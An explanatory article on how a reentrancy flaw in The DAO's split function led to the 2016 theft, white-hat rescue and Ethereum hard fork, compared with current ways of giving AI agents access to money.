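# The DAO's 2016 collapse and what it shows about giving AI agents control of money

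## What The DAO was, and what AI agents with wallets are

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a public blockchain, with no directors or staff. In the spring of 2016, investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. They were supposed to vote on which projects to finance, but the fund never financed any. In June, someone used a flaw in the code to move out about a third of the money, and a month later Ethereum's users changed the network to return it.

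Ten years on, people are letting AI agents, which are systems built on language models, shop, book travel and trade cryptocurrency for them. Some writers see The DAO as a warning about these agents. Others think the two have little in common beyond the word "autonomous". Deciding which view is right requires knowing what The DAO's code could do with money, what an AI agent can do with it, and who is responsible for each.

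### Blockchains, ether and smart contracts

A blockchain is a record of transactions, with identical copies kept on many computers that belong to different people. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey edited by the computer scientists Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, compares it to a public bulletin board where people can post messages but not remove them. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the messages, so everyone sees the same record and nobody can spend the same coin twice. The people who run the computers earn fees in the network's own currency, which on Ethereum is ether.

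An owner of ether spends it by signing a message with a private key, a secret number tied to one account. The network checks the signature and the balance, but it cannot check who is holding the key or why.

A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold money and pays it out when the conditions in its code are met. Like a person's account, it has an address and a balance, but it has no private key, so only its code can move its money. When someone sends it a message, every computer on the network runs the code with that message as input. The code is deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), so all the copies of the record stay identical.

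This design also makes a contract hard to change. Its code is stored in the shared record, and Ethereum has no command that lets the author edit it later. If someone altered the code on a single computer, that computer would get different results and no longer agree with the rest of the network. Developers who expect to make repairs have to prepare for them, for instance by writing a contract that passes every message on to a second contract, whose address an authorised person can replace. However, anyone who can replace the code in this way can also take the money.

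Payments are permanent for a related reason. A bank can reverse a transfer because it keeps the ledger and can write a correcting entry, but nobody can do this alone on a public blockchain. Once the network has settled a payment, only the recipient can send the ether back. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a review of 317 works on connecting AI agents to blockchains, Algithami (2026) attributes billions of dollars in irreversible losses to vulnerable contracts and mistaken transactions. The only way around this permanence is a hard fork, in which a great many of the network's participants agree to adopt new rules, as they did for The DAO.

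### The fund and its rules

Slock.it, a German start-up that wanted to control door locks with smart contracts, created The DAO. Christoph Jentzsch, a Slock.it founder, had written a white paper on how to run an organization by code. He complained that people in ordinary companies do not always follow the rules or agree on what the rules require. Under his plan, a program would apply the same rules to everyone, and investors would keep control of their money without having to trust a manager. The fund's website promised an organization that operated "solely with the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code".

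The DAO sold its tokens from 30 April to 28 May 2016. Anyone could send ether to its contract and receive tokens, which carried votes and a claim on future profits. A hundred tokens cost 1 ether at the start and 1.5 by the end. Buyers paid about 12 million ether, worth some $150 million when the sale closed, for about 1.15 billion tokens. During May the fund came to hold nearly 14% of all the ether in existence, which helps to explain why its problems affected Ethereum as a whole. Ownership was fairly spread out. In the middle of the sale, the largest investor had less than 4% of the tokens, though the top hundred together had just over 46%.

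The American securities regulator, the SEC (2017), later investigated the sale but brought no charges. It concluded that the tokens were securities, so the sellers should have registered the offer unless an exemption applied, and that a fund made of code got no special treatment under the law.

To get money from The DAO, a contractor was meant to put a smart contract with the terms of the work on the blockchain, then submit a proposal asking for funding. Token holders had at least two weeks to debate and vote, and their votes were weighted by the number of tokens they held. Those who voted could not sell their tokens or leave the fund until that vote was over. A proposal passed if most of the votes were in favour and the turnout met a quorum, which rose with the sum requested from a fifth of all tokens to a little over half. Anyone could then send the message that made the program pay.

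Curators screened contractors' proposals before the vote. Slock.it chose eleven well-known people in the Ethereum world for the role, including Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin. They kept the list of addresses that The DAO could pay, and a proposal to pay any other address could not go forward. They were supposed to confirm that each proposal came from an identifiable person or organization, and that the code on the blockchain was the code the contractor had described. In practice, they had wide discretion over which proposals reached a vote, and when. They could also halve the quorum every two weeks if too few people were voting. Without their intervention, the program would lower the quorum only after a year in which no proposal had met it. The curators could not spend the money themselves.

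The "unstoppable code" automated less than the slogan suggests. It counted votes, held the ether and made the payments, but people decided which projects deserved money, and other people decided who could receive it.

A majority of token holders could in principle have voted to pay the whole fund to themselves. Jentzsch's answer to this danger was the split, a procedure that let an investor leave with a share of the ether. It needed no majority vote or curator approval, because it was meant to protect investors from both the majority and the curators. The investor proposed a new curator (usually the investor), waited a week, and then called a function in the contract. The program moved the investor's share into a new copy of the fund, called a child DAO, which ran on the same code and could pay nothing out for about four weeks. The flaw that emptied a third of the fund was in the code for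 splits.

Nobody could fix such a flaw by editing the contract's code directly. Token holders could vote to move all the ether to a corrected contract, but this was slow. The curators had to have approved the new contract's address, and more than half of all tokens had to take part in the vote.

### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. By itself it only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a function that sends a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

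The owner of such a system states a goal in everyday language and leaves the steps open, whereas a smart contract's programmer has to write down every condition under which money moves. Algithami says the central difficulty in joining the two technologies is that a model can produce different outputs from the same input, while Ethereum executes whatever it receives exactly and irreversibly. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on blockchain payments by AI agents, describes the change from smart contracts to AI agents as a move from "rule-bound execution to delegated economic action".

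Not everything sold as an agent has this kind of freedom. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which classifies systems that combine AI with blockchains, places agents on a scale of autonomy. Assistive agents analyse and recommend, semi-autonomous agents carry out transactions within fixed permissions, and fully autonomous agents manage their own funds and sign transactions without human approval. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, is stricter. It reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for a system that runs on a language model, keeps funds or payment credentials over time, deals with outside systems such as exchanges, and plans and makes payments without a person approving each one. A trading bot that follows fixed rules does not qualify, and neither does an assistant that has to ask before it buys. The DAO would not qualify either, because it had no AI model.

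### Three ways to give an agent money

The most direct method is to give the agent its own private key. The agent can then sign any transaction from the key's account at any time, and the network will accept it. Algithami calls a key a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it can use it, as with cash. If someone copies the key, nobody can cancel it the way a website's operator can cancel a password, so the owner can only hurry to move the money to another account.

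Alternatively, a company can run the wallet, keeping the key and receiving payment requests from the agent. Ordinary software then sits between the model and the money. It can enforce a spending policy, meaning limits on the amount, payee or time that hold whatever the model writes. The company can also refuse a request or freeze the account. Intermediate arrangements include splitting the signing power among several parties so that no single one can pay alone, or keeping the funds in a smart contract with its own rules about who can spend what. All of these controls work before the payment. If the money then travels over a blockchain, the company can't call it back any more than anyone else can.

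The third method leaves the money in the ordinary card system and gives the agent permission to use it. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a recent example, ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user adds a card once. Before the agent buys something, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. The card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. It is less clear how they would apply if the agent chose badly and the user approved the purchase in a hurry.

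Under the definition in *SoK*, an agent that pays in this way is only a co-pilot, because a person confirms every purchase. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, setting limits on spending, categories or periods instead of confirming each payment.

### Automation and autonomy

Companies that sell wallets for agents often advertise that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since it can then earn and spend by itself. Allen and colleagues list this among the misconceptions of their field and distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following a fixed program. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Today's AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, and smart contracts like The DAO have execution autonomy. A wallet gives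 an agent neither kind, only automation, which is the ability to transact without a person in the loop. An agent can get that from a bank's software as easily as from a blockchain.

On these terms, The DAO and a typical AI agent are close to opposites. The DAO's code exercised no judgement and nobody could turn it off, whereas an agent exercises a great deal of judgement and its operator can stop it by shutting down the server. But stopping an agent doesn't reverse the payments it has already made, and any it made in ether are as final as The DAO's were. The two kinds of autonomy could also occur together. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with decentralized systems may produce agents that nobody can stop, although they leave open how realistic that threat is.

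### How much agents spend now

Most people who let an agent spend their money do so through a consumer assistant. One of these, Meta's Muse, became available on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, according to figures from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its credit limits.

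OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched it in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened it to those paying $20 on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). American subscribers at both levels can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots has room to grow, since OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). But Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

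Agents also pay over blockchains, where the numbers are harder to interpret. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in October, in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, that the analysis firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain launched by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It is hard to tell from this count how much money was involved or how many of the payers were acting on their own. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency investment agents, notes that a blockchain shows what an address did but not who or what prompted it. Of the ten projects in its survey, only three actively traded with pooled money, the arrangement most like The DAO's. Five gave advice or ran simulations.

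The table compares The DAO, under the rules it had at its launch, with the three ways of giving an agent money.

| | The DAO | Agent with its own key | Agent with a wallet run by a service | Agent with a card (ChatGPT Wallet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can trigger a payment** | Anyone, after a successful vote; any investor who leaves by a split | The agent, or anyone who has the key | The agent, by a request to the service | The agent, once the user approves |
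| **What decides it** | Fixed code, which counts the votes and checks the curators' list; for a split, the code alone | The model's output | The model's output, within any spending policy | The model's proposal and the user's approval |
| **Who can change the rules** | Nobody can edit the code; a vote can move the money to a new contract | The agent's operator | The operator and the service | The user, OpenAI and the card networks |
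| **Whether it can be undone** | No, short of a change to Ethereum itself | Only if the recipient sends it back | The service can refuse beforehand; a blockchain payment is then final | Sometimes, through a refund or a card dispute |

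## How the flaw let one investor withdraw repeatedly, and why the checks missed it

The split procedure was meant to let an investor leave The DAO with one share of its ether, but the order of the program's steps let an investor collect the same share many times. Daian (2016), then a doctoral student at Cornell University, explained the flaw in *Analysis of the DAO exploit* within about a day of the theft, using the fund's public code and transaction record.

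### The order of the steps

Once the week's wait was over, the investor called a function named splitDAO, which did four things in this order:

1. It calculated the investor's share of the ether.
2. It moved that share into the child DAO.
3. It paid the investor any reward due, meaning a share of the profits from projects the fund had financed.
4. It set the investor's token balance to zero.

The calculation in step 1 was a single line:

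amount moved = investor's balance × ether recorded for the split ÷ total tokens

The program had saved the ether and token totals when the split began, so they did not fall as money left. Only the investor's balance would change, and the program did not update it until the end.

The mistake was to pay the reward before changing the balance. When a payment on Ethereum goes to a smart contract, the recipient's code runs while the program that sent the payment waits. In The DAO's case, the recipient's code could use that wait to request the split again. The first run had already moved the ether but had not changed the balance, so the second run read the old balance, moved the same amount again, and waited at the same reward payment.

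Programmers call this a recursive-call flaw, or reentrancy, because someone enters the function again before it has finished. Emin Gün Sirer, who taught computer science at Cornell in 2016, compares it to a badly designed cash machine in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* (2026). The machine checks the customer's balance, hands over the money and only then deducts it from the account. This order would do no harm at a real machine, since the customer can't start a second withdrawal while the notes are still coming out. The DAO, however, let the recipient start another withdrawal before the first had been deducted.

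Suppose a fund holds 1,000 ether and has issued 1,000 tokens, and one investor has 10 of them. The investor's share is 10 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 ether. The table shows what happens if the investor's code calls the split again during each reward payment. The last column shows the same calls when the program sets the balance to zero before sending any ether.

| Pass | Balance on record | Ether moved | Total moved so far | Ether moved if the program zeroes the balance first |
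|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 0 |

After thirty passes, an investor who owned 1% of the fund has moved 30% of it. If the investor's balance is zero by the second pass, the share is 0 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000, and no more money leaves.

Ethereum limits how many calls can be nested, and Daian estimated that this capped the gain from a single run at about thirtyfold. The attacker got around the step that zeroed the balance at the end, and repeated the run until about 3.6 million ether had gone. Buterin (2016) pointed out in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, his 17 June announcement of the attack, that all the passes in a run belonged to one transaction. Nobody could therefore have intervened between them. The ether went into a child DAO, where the fund's rules kept it locked for about four weeks.

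A comment in the source code, next to the line that fetched the reward, reads "be nice, and get his rewards". The DAO had no profits to share because it had never financed anything, but when the reward due was zero, the program still sent a payment of zero, which set off the recipient's code.

### Standard repairs

The simplest repair is for the program to update its records before it pays anyone, and to restore the balance if the payment fails. Christian Reitwiessner, the main developer of Solidity, the language in which Slock.it wrote The DAO, recommended this in *Smart Contract Security* (2016), a week before the theft. His example is an auction that refunds losing bidders, which he makes safe by clearing each debt before sending the refund instead of after. The DAO's split function needed the same change, which would have meant moving a few lines.

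A programmer can also use a lock, or mutex. The program sets a marker when a function starts, removes it when the function ends, and refuses any call that arrives in between. Peter Vessenes, founder of the Blockchain Foundation, suggested both the reordering and the lock in a June 2016 blog post, which the user BokkyPooBah reproduced on the question-and-answer site Ethereum Stack Exchange.

If two functions rely on the same balance and only one has a lock, a recipient can come back in through the other. *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* (2016), posted on Sirer's blog Hacking Distributed the month after the theft, discusses a 31-line contract that an attacker could drain even though its code checks its own records at the start of each function. The post recommends that programmers avoid calling other contracts. If they have to, it says they should either make the call the last thing the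 function does or put locks on every function in the contract.

Ethereum users pay for computation in units called gas, and code stops when its gas runs out. This provides a further safeguard, because Solidity's ordinary command for sending ether gives the recipient's code too little gas to set off another payment. Reitwiessner observed that this limit made his unsafe auction harmless in practice, although he still called it a bad example. The DAO paid rewards with a different command, which passed on all the available gas.

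Ethereum's developers could have prevented the problem in every contract by forbidding any contract to run a second time before its first run had finished. Buterin considered this two days after the theft, in the Ethereum Foundation's *thinking smart contract security* (2016), but he thought a ban would probably confuse programmers in new ways and that Ethereum needed a better solution. So in 2016, whoever wrote a contract had to avoid the flaw themselves.

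### Warnings before The DAO

Experts had known about the hazard for almost two years. According to Sirer, his colleague Andrew Miller warned about re-entrant contracts in August 2014, nearly a year before Ethereum opened to the public. The Ethereum Foundation then commissioned the security firm Least Authority to report on the part of Ethereum that runs contracts, and the report came out in March 2015. Hacking Distributed's *Scanning Live Ethereum Contracts for the "Unchecked-Send" Bug* (2016) says that programmers had fair warning about contracts that send messages to each other from that report onward. The official Ethereum documentation and a University of Maryland guide also advised programmers on how to avoid such mistakes.

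Least Authority's reviewers, including Miller, were examining Ethereum itself, and nobody had yet written The DAO. Miller, Warner and colleagues said in *Ethereum* that their contribution was not a "security audit" as such. A general warning could alert programmers to the hazard, but somebody still had to find it in each new program.

The advice was also less settled than it looks in hindsight. Reitwiessner admitted in June 2016 that some examples Solidity's developers had first considered best practice turned out to be the opposite. They had recently corrected the documentation, but he doubted that many people had noticed.

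### Reviews of the code

Slock.it hired Deja vu Security to examine its code before the sale, a job that took five days by Slock.it's account. Slock.it announced that "one of the world's leading security audit companies" had reviewed the generic framework, the code anyone could use to start a fund like The DAO.

The public record does not show what Deja vu's security audit found. Slock.it linked only a three-page report, according to Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016). When people asked for the full version after the theft, the firm's chief executive, Adam Cecchetti, replied on Reddit that it did not discuss its work without the client's written consent. The reviewers may have missed the flaw, not been asked to check the split function, or raised a concern that Slock.it did not act on. Investors could not tell which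 before the theft either, but The DAO's promoters still cited "a private security audit" as one reason to assume the contract was secure.

Five days might have been reasonable for a small experiment. Jentzsch (2016) says in *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* that Slock.it deliberately kept the code simple, and that the fund grew to about ten times the size anyone had expected. The checking did not increase to match. Vinay Gupta, who had coordinated Ethereum's release, said afterwards that there was "no way" the contract had received enough scrutiny for something that held $160 million.

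Reitwiessner, who designed Solidity, had also looked at the code. Sirer mentioned this on the day of the theft, in Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), and concluded that if Reitwiessner could not make such a contract secure, no one could. Slock.it listed Reitwiessner as an adviser, so he was not an outsider. But he knew enough to spot the flaw, since he had described the same pattern in public a week before the attack.

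Sirer blamed the Solidity language, in which a line that pays someone looks like any other instruction and doesn't show that a stranger's code may run at that point. He thought a language for secure contracts should have no such hidden actions.

Daian's explanation fits the evidence better. He says reviewers tend to read one function at a time and assume that if a function is safe, calling it is safe. The split function would have been harmless if it had not called the reward function. The reward function could look harmless on its own, especially after Slock.it repaired it in June. The danger came from using them together in the wrong order. If he is right, a second expert reading the code the same way might well have missed the flaw too.

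Slock.it had also published the code so that anyone could check it. After the theft, Slock.it's chief operating officer, Stephan Tual, called the flaw "unthinkable" and wondered how "thousands of pairs of eyes" had missed it. Nobody knows how many people had read the split function. Members of the public had no duty to read it, and The DAO offered no reward for finding a mistake.

Five of the eleven curators had to sign before an address could go on the list of permitted payees, but reviewing splits was not one of their duties. A split proposal asked for no ether, and the result of the vote on it had no effect. Once the week had passed, the split function sent out the ether without checking the list. The attacker's proposal, number 59, was titled "Lonely, so Lonely" and looked like a request from one more investor who wanted to leave.

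### The call for a moratorium

The best-known warning about The DAO appeared on 26 May 2016, two days before the sale ended. In *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”*, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) asked the curators to stop approving new payees until someone had updated the fund. Sirer remembers publishing the document before it was finished, so that hundreds of people could watch the three of them type.

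They found seven problems in the fund's voting and withdrawal rules. The basic one was a bias towards voting yes. Because voting locked investors in, someone who thought a proposal was bad was better off leaving than voting against it. A large investor could exploit this by casting a block of yes votes at the last moment. By late May, one investor already held 7.7% of the tokens, more than three-quarters of the yes votes needed to pass a small proposal on the minimum turnout.

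Leaving was also risky, because an attacker could follow an investor into a child DAO, buy more than half of its tokens, and block the investor from taking the money out. The attacker could then demand a ransom. The paper also questioned whether the curators would recognise a group of large investors emptying the fund through many ordinary-looking proposals instead of a single outrageous one. The other three problems were two ways to manipulate the token price and a way to trap voters in a long vote while their money was spent through a shorter one.

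In all seven cases, the program works as intended and people exploit the rules. The recursive-call flaw, which does not appear in the paper, is a different kind of problem because the program fails to keep a correct record of what it has paid.

In his recent account, Sirer writes that the attacker exploited some of the vulnerabilities "we warned about", and he presents Miller's 2014 warning as part of the reason for going public. This may be an accurate memory of what worried him, but the draft of 26 May doesn't mention recursive calls. The paper was about splits, and it acknowledges comments from Miller, one of the first people to describe the hazard, and Jentzsch, one of the people who knew The DAO best, but it still came out without mentioning the flaw.

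Even so, the paper identified the withdrawal process as one of the fund's two basic weaknesses, and warned that a bug in a smart contract can make money impossible to recover. Among other changes, it proposed a function that would let investors withdraw ether immediately. That would have ended the ransom problem, but the new function would have had the same flaw if a programmer had made it send the payment before recording the withdrawal.

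A moratorium would not have stopped the theft directly, because splits did not depend on the list of payees. At most, it would have allowed time for an upgrade, and at the end of May nobody had reported that the split function needed one.

Slock.it made its own security proposal the same day. The company says in *DAO.Security* (2016) that it had first planned a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, and several outside audits of The DAO's code. After community members objected to the cost and complexity, Slock.it dropped both and offered one full-time expert for a year at 8,000 ether. At the proposal's price of $12 per ether, that was $96,000, less than 0.1% of what the fund held. The offer included a free interim version of the code, but the planned changes were meant to deal with "social" attacks. The DAO never funded the proposal.

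### Twelve days in June

The flaw came to light in June through a chain of people, most of whom had no responsibility for The DAO. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) traces the chain. Early in the month Reitwiessner, under his GitHub username chriseth, remarked on what Vessenes called a "terrible, terrible attack on wallet contracts". Vessenes explained the problem on his blog. Someone from Maker, another Ethereum project, read the post, and Maker tested the attack successfully on one of its own contracts. A DAO forum member with the username eththrowa then read about Maker's test, looked at The DAO's code, and found the same pattern in the part that paid rewards.

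On 10 June, Reitwiessner published his advice on the Ethereum Foundation's blog. He explained that a recipient could call back into the paying contract during a payment, and showed how to write the code safely. He mentioned The DAO only as an example of how to avoid an unrelated problem with counting votes.

Slock.it's Tual answered eththrowa on the forum and posted a link to a repair a day later. On 12 June the company published a statement whose headline began "No DAO funds at risk".

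The argument behind the statement was sensible, but it applied only to the reward money. Eththrowa had found the flaw in the reward code, where a recipient could exploit it to collect the same reward several times. The DAO had not earned any profits, so it had no rewards to steal. But the split function also called the reward code while the investor's balance was still on record, which put the main fund at risk.

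Slock.it's repair, version 1.1, changed the reward function to record each reward before paying it, so nobody could collect a reward twice. But the split function still called the reward function before setting the balance to zero, and a reward of zero still triggered an empty payment that ran the recipient's code. Daian concluded that version 1.1 was open to the same attack as the original.

The developers therefore knew about the pattern at least four days before the theft and had corrected one instance of it. They do not seem to have checked every function that relied on the corrected code. No one else publicly pointed out the flaw in the split function at the time. CoinDesk's report of 14 June presented the matter as a successful test of how a leaderless organization solves problems. On 16 June, Hacking Distributed listed The DAO among several prominent contracts with programming mistakes,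 but the post was about a related bug, in which a program does not check whether a payment has failed.

A split could go ahead only a week after it was requested, so the request used in the theft of 17 June must have been on the blockchain by 10 June. It was already publicly visible when Slock.it said that the funds were safe.

### Why a patch would have come too late

If Slock.it had noticed the problem in the split function on 13 June, when Tual announced the upgrades, it could have written a correct version within hours. Taylor Gerring of the Ethereum Foundation told CoinDesk that the vulnerability required only more careful programming, not a change to Ethereum. This was true for future contracts, but the one that held the money was already on the blockchain.

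The DAO could move its ether to corrected code only by transferring it to a new contract, which required the curators' approval and a two-week vote. Even if the curators had approved the new address at once and the vote had opened on 13 June, it would have ended on 27 June, ten days after the theft.

A vote to replace the contract could also have failed for lack of turnout. CoinDesk counted 23,000 members with voting rights, but Mark and colleagues had pointed out that nobody knew how many were inactive, and feared that a vote to replace the curators could fail for this reason. The lock on voters added to the problem, because an investor who voted for the repair had to stay in the faulty contract for the whole two weeks. During that time the corrected code would have been public, and anyone could have compared it with the old version to find the flaw.

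Moving the fund to a safe contract would also have cost investors a few million dollars. The program kept the extra that late buyers had paid for their tokens in a separate account, which held about 275,000 ether on 26 May. Hacking Distributed reported on the day of the theft that the upgrade procedure could not transfer this account.

Individual investors could not simply take their money out. A split only moved it into a child DAO, which had the same flaw as its parent. Investors could sell their tokens on an exchange right away, but this only passed the risk to the buyer and left the ether in The DAO.

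A pause function, which lets a trusted person stop all payments for a while, would have helped. The DAO didn't have one, so neither the curators nor Slock.it could stop a split.

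## How people took the money back: the white-hat transfers and the hard fork

On 17 June 2016, the attacker could not yet spend the 3.6 million ether, because the child DAO holding it could not pay anything out for about 27 days. This delay was the new fund's creation period and was not designed to prevent theft. The attacker would then have to submit a proposal and wait two more weeks for the vote, as the video maker Junion (2021) explains in *The DAO hack*. The money could not leave before about 28 July, so Ethereum's users had about 41 days to agree on what to do.

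The withdrawals had stopped after about six hours, for reasons that are still unclear. By then 30% of the fund was gone. The rest was still in The DAO, where anyone who understood the flaw could take it the same way.

### What the stolen ether was worth

Published figures for the theft differ by more than $10 million. *From Technology to Society* (2020), an academic overview of DAOs, gives about $50 million, while Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, reported more than $60 million the day after the attack. Both figures refer to the same 3.6 million ether. The price of ether fell from over $20 to under $13 after the news, so the dollar value depends on which price a writer used. More recent figures are far larger because the price later rose more than a hundredfold. Protos' *The DAO hacked again, but this time it's the good guys* valued the same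 ether at close to $8 billion in early 2026.

| When | Approximate price of one ether | Value of 3.6 million ether |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the theft | $20 | $72 million |
| After the first fall in price | $15 | $54 million |
| Day of the hard fork, 20 July 2016 | $12.50 | $45 million |
| Early 2026 | $2,200 | $8 billion |

### The white-hat transfers

White-hat hackers break into systems to protect them. On the day of the theft, Alex Van de Sande, a designer at the Ethereum Foundation, gathered a few developers to move the remaining ether before another thief could. They called themselves the Robin Hood group. Van de Sande was one of The DAO's curators, but the role gave him no power over the ether, so the group had to use the same flaw as the attacker.

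A new split would have taken a week to open, so they needed to join one that another investor had already requested. According to Junion, they chose proposal 71, which was due to close within hours. Van de Sande's internet connection in Rio de Janeiro failed with half an hour left, and he missed the deadline. The next day he tried to reassemble the group for another split, but the others were busy.

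On 21 June someone began draining The DAO again, a few ether at a time. The group then joined split 78, which was about to close and whose curator they had identified. Several large investors gave them 6 million tokens, about half a percent of the total, which let them withdraw more ether on each pass. Other attackers joined in, but the group was faster and secured 7.2 million ether. Van de Sande wrote on Twitter, "DAO IS BEING SECURELY DRAINED. DO NOT PANIC". When ForkLog (2016) reported the operation, the group's main address held about $89 million in ether and The DAO had a little over $4 million left.

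The rescue succeeded largely because the first attacker had stopped. At the pace of 17 June, the attacker would have drained the other 70% of the fund in about 14 more hours, but the volunteers needed four days.

The white-hat rescue was also incomplete. The group had moved the ether into another child DAO with the same code and waiting period, so they could not simply hand it back. Hacking Distributed (2016) reported on 28 June that the attacker had been following other investors into their splits and could now attack them too, a tactic that Mark, Zamfir and Sirer had warned about in May. The post estimated that without a change to Ethereum, investors would lose between 30% and all of their ether. If the white hats kept control of the ether they had moved and shared it out equally, investors would get back 0.70 ether for each ether invested.

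### The abandoned soft fork

While the volunteers were working, Ethereum's developers prepared to freeze the money with a soft fork. In a soft fork, miners, who then ran the computers that added blocks of transactions to the blockchain, agree to apply stricter rules than before. A majority of miners is enough, because everyone else's software still accepts the blocks they produce.

On the day of the theft, Buterin announced a proposal to freeze the money. From a chosen block onwards, miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or a child DAO. He stressed that there would be "NO ROLLBACK", meaning that miners would not undo any transaction or block. The freeze was meant only to allow time to discuss whether and how to return the money. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported a personal statement in which Buterin supported the idea "on balance" and recognised strong arguments on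 both sides.

On 24 June the Ethereum Foundation released a version of Geth, its software for running Ethereum, that let miners vote on the freeze. They would vote through the gas limit, a ceiling on the computation each block can contain, which miners can raise or lower slightly (Szilágyi, 2016, *DAO Wars*). Supporters of the freeze would push the limit down from 4.7 million, and opponents would keep it there. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, about six days later, every miner running the new software would apply the freeze, including those who had voted against it. Miners who did not update were counted as voting against the freeze.

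The freeze would also have affected innocent investors, because it blocked every child DAO, not only the attacker's. Szilágyi proposed that a later update exempt investors who had left properly. A few approved accounts could have retrieved the frozen ether and returned it to its owners.

The Hacking Distributed post of 28 June, two days before the freeze was due to start, showed that the soft fork would expose the whole network to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a system with useless work. Normally the sender of a transaction pays for the computation even if the transaction fails, which makes flooding expensive. Under the soft fork, miners could not include a forbidden transaction in a block, so they could not charge for it, but they would often have to run it to discover that it was forbidden. An attacker could therefore make miners do a great deal of computation without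 paying for it, and could get those transactions picked first by offering high fees that would never be charged. Ethereum would have kept producing blocks, but most of them would have been empty.

Miners could not reliably screen out these transactions, because there is no general way to tell what a program will do without running it. The post suggested partial remedies, such as a lower gas limit for each transaction or a ban on addresses that sent forbidden ones. According to the post, the thief was unlikely to bother with such an attack, and the greater danger was people who had bet on a fall in the price of ether or who would attack for amusement.

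The developers designed, released and dropped the soft fork within two weeks, and the mistake in it was theirs, not The DAO's. The post had described a hard fork as technically the cleanest and most secure option, but set aside the question of whether it was right in principle.

### What the hard fork changed

A hard fork gives the network new rules that older software does not accept, so everyone has to update or end up on a separate chain. The usual purpose is to change how Ethereum works from then on. This one left all the ordinary rules alone and made a single exception to them. Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, the official record of the fork, calls it an "irregular state change". It worked as follows:

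1. At block 1,880,000, the developers fixed a list of 116 accounts. It contained The DAO, every child DAO, and their separate accounts for late buyers' extra payments.
2. They put a refund contract, WithdrawDAO, on the blockchain.
3. At the start of block 1,920,000, on 20 July 2016, the updated software moved all the ether in the listed accounts to the refund contract. No owner signed a transaction and none of the accounts' own code ran.
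4. Investors could then hand in their tokens to the refund contract and receive 1 ether for every 100.

The third step broke the rule that ether moves only when the owner signs a payment or a contract's own code makes one. Computers with the updated software applied the exception and calculated different balances from computers without it, and each group rejected the other's blocks from then on. The first ten blocks on the new chain had to carry the text "dao-hard-fork" so software could tell the two chains apart.

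The refund contract had only a few lines of working code, and they avoided the mistake that had emptied The DAO. The contract took the investor's tokens before it sent the ether, and cancelled the whole transaction if the payment failed. It also used Solidity's ordinary payment command, which passes on very little gas.

A second function sent any surplus to an account that the curators controlled. With tokens valued at 1 ether per 100, the program calculated it as:

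surplus = ether in the contract + tokens already handed in − all tokens

If all the tokens were worth 1,000 ether and investors had handed in 400 ether's worth, the contract would still owe 600, and any ether it held beyond that would be surplus. Wilcke (2016) explained in *To fork or not to fork* that the theft and the split procedure had interacted to leave some ether that did not match any investor's tokens. The curators were to distribute it case by case, along with the extra payments from late buyers.

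The fork erased no blocks, although press accounts often describe it as a rollback. *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) refers to a "full rollback" of the malicious transactions, and Protos says that the fork restored the blockchain to its state before the hack. Going back to the last block before the theft would have cancelled everything that anyone had done on Ethereum in the following 33 days. Anyone can still look up the attacker's transactions on both chains. On the new chain, the fork moved the ether from those transactions elsewhere at block 1,920,000.

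### How people agreed to it

On 15 July, five days before the fork, Wilcke, who led the work on Geth, announced that the Foundation would set Geth's default by carbonvote, an online poll of people who owned ether. He wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. But Geth needed a default setting, and the attacker's waiting period had just ended.

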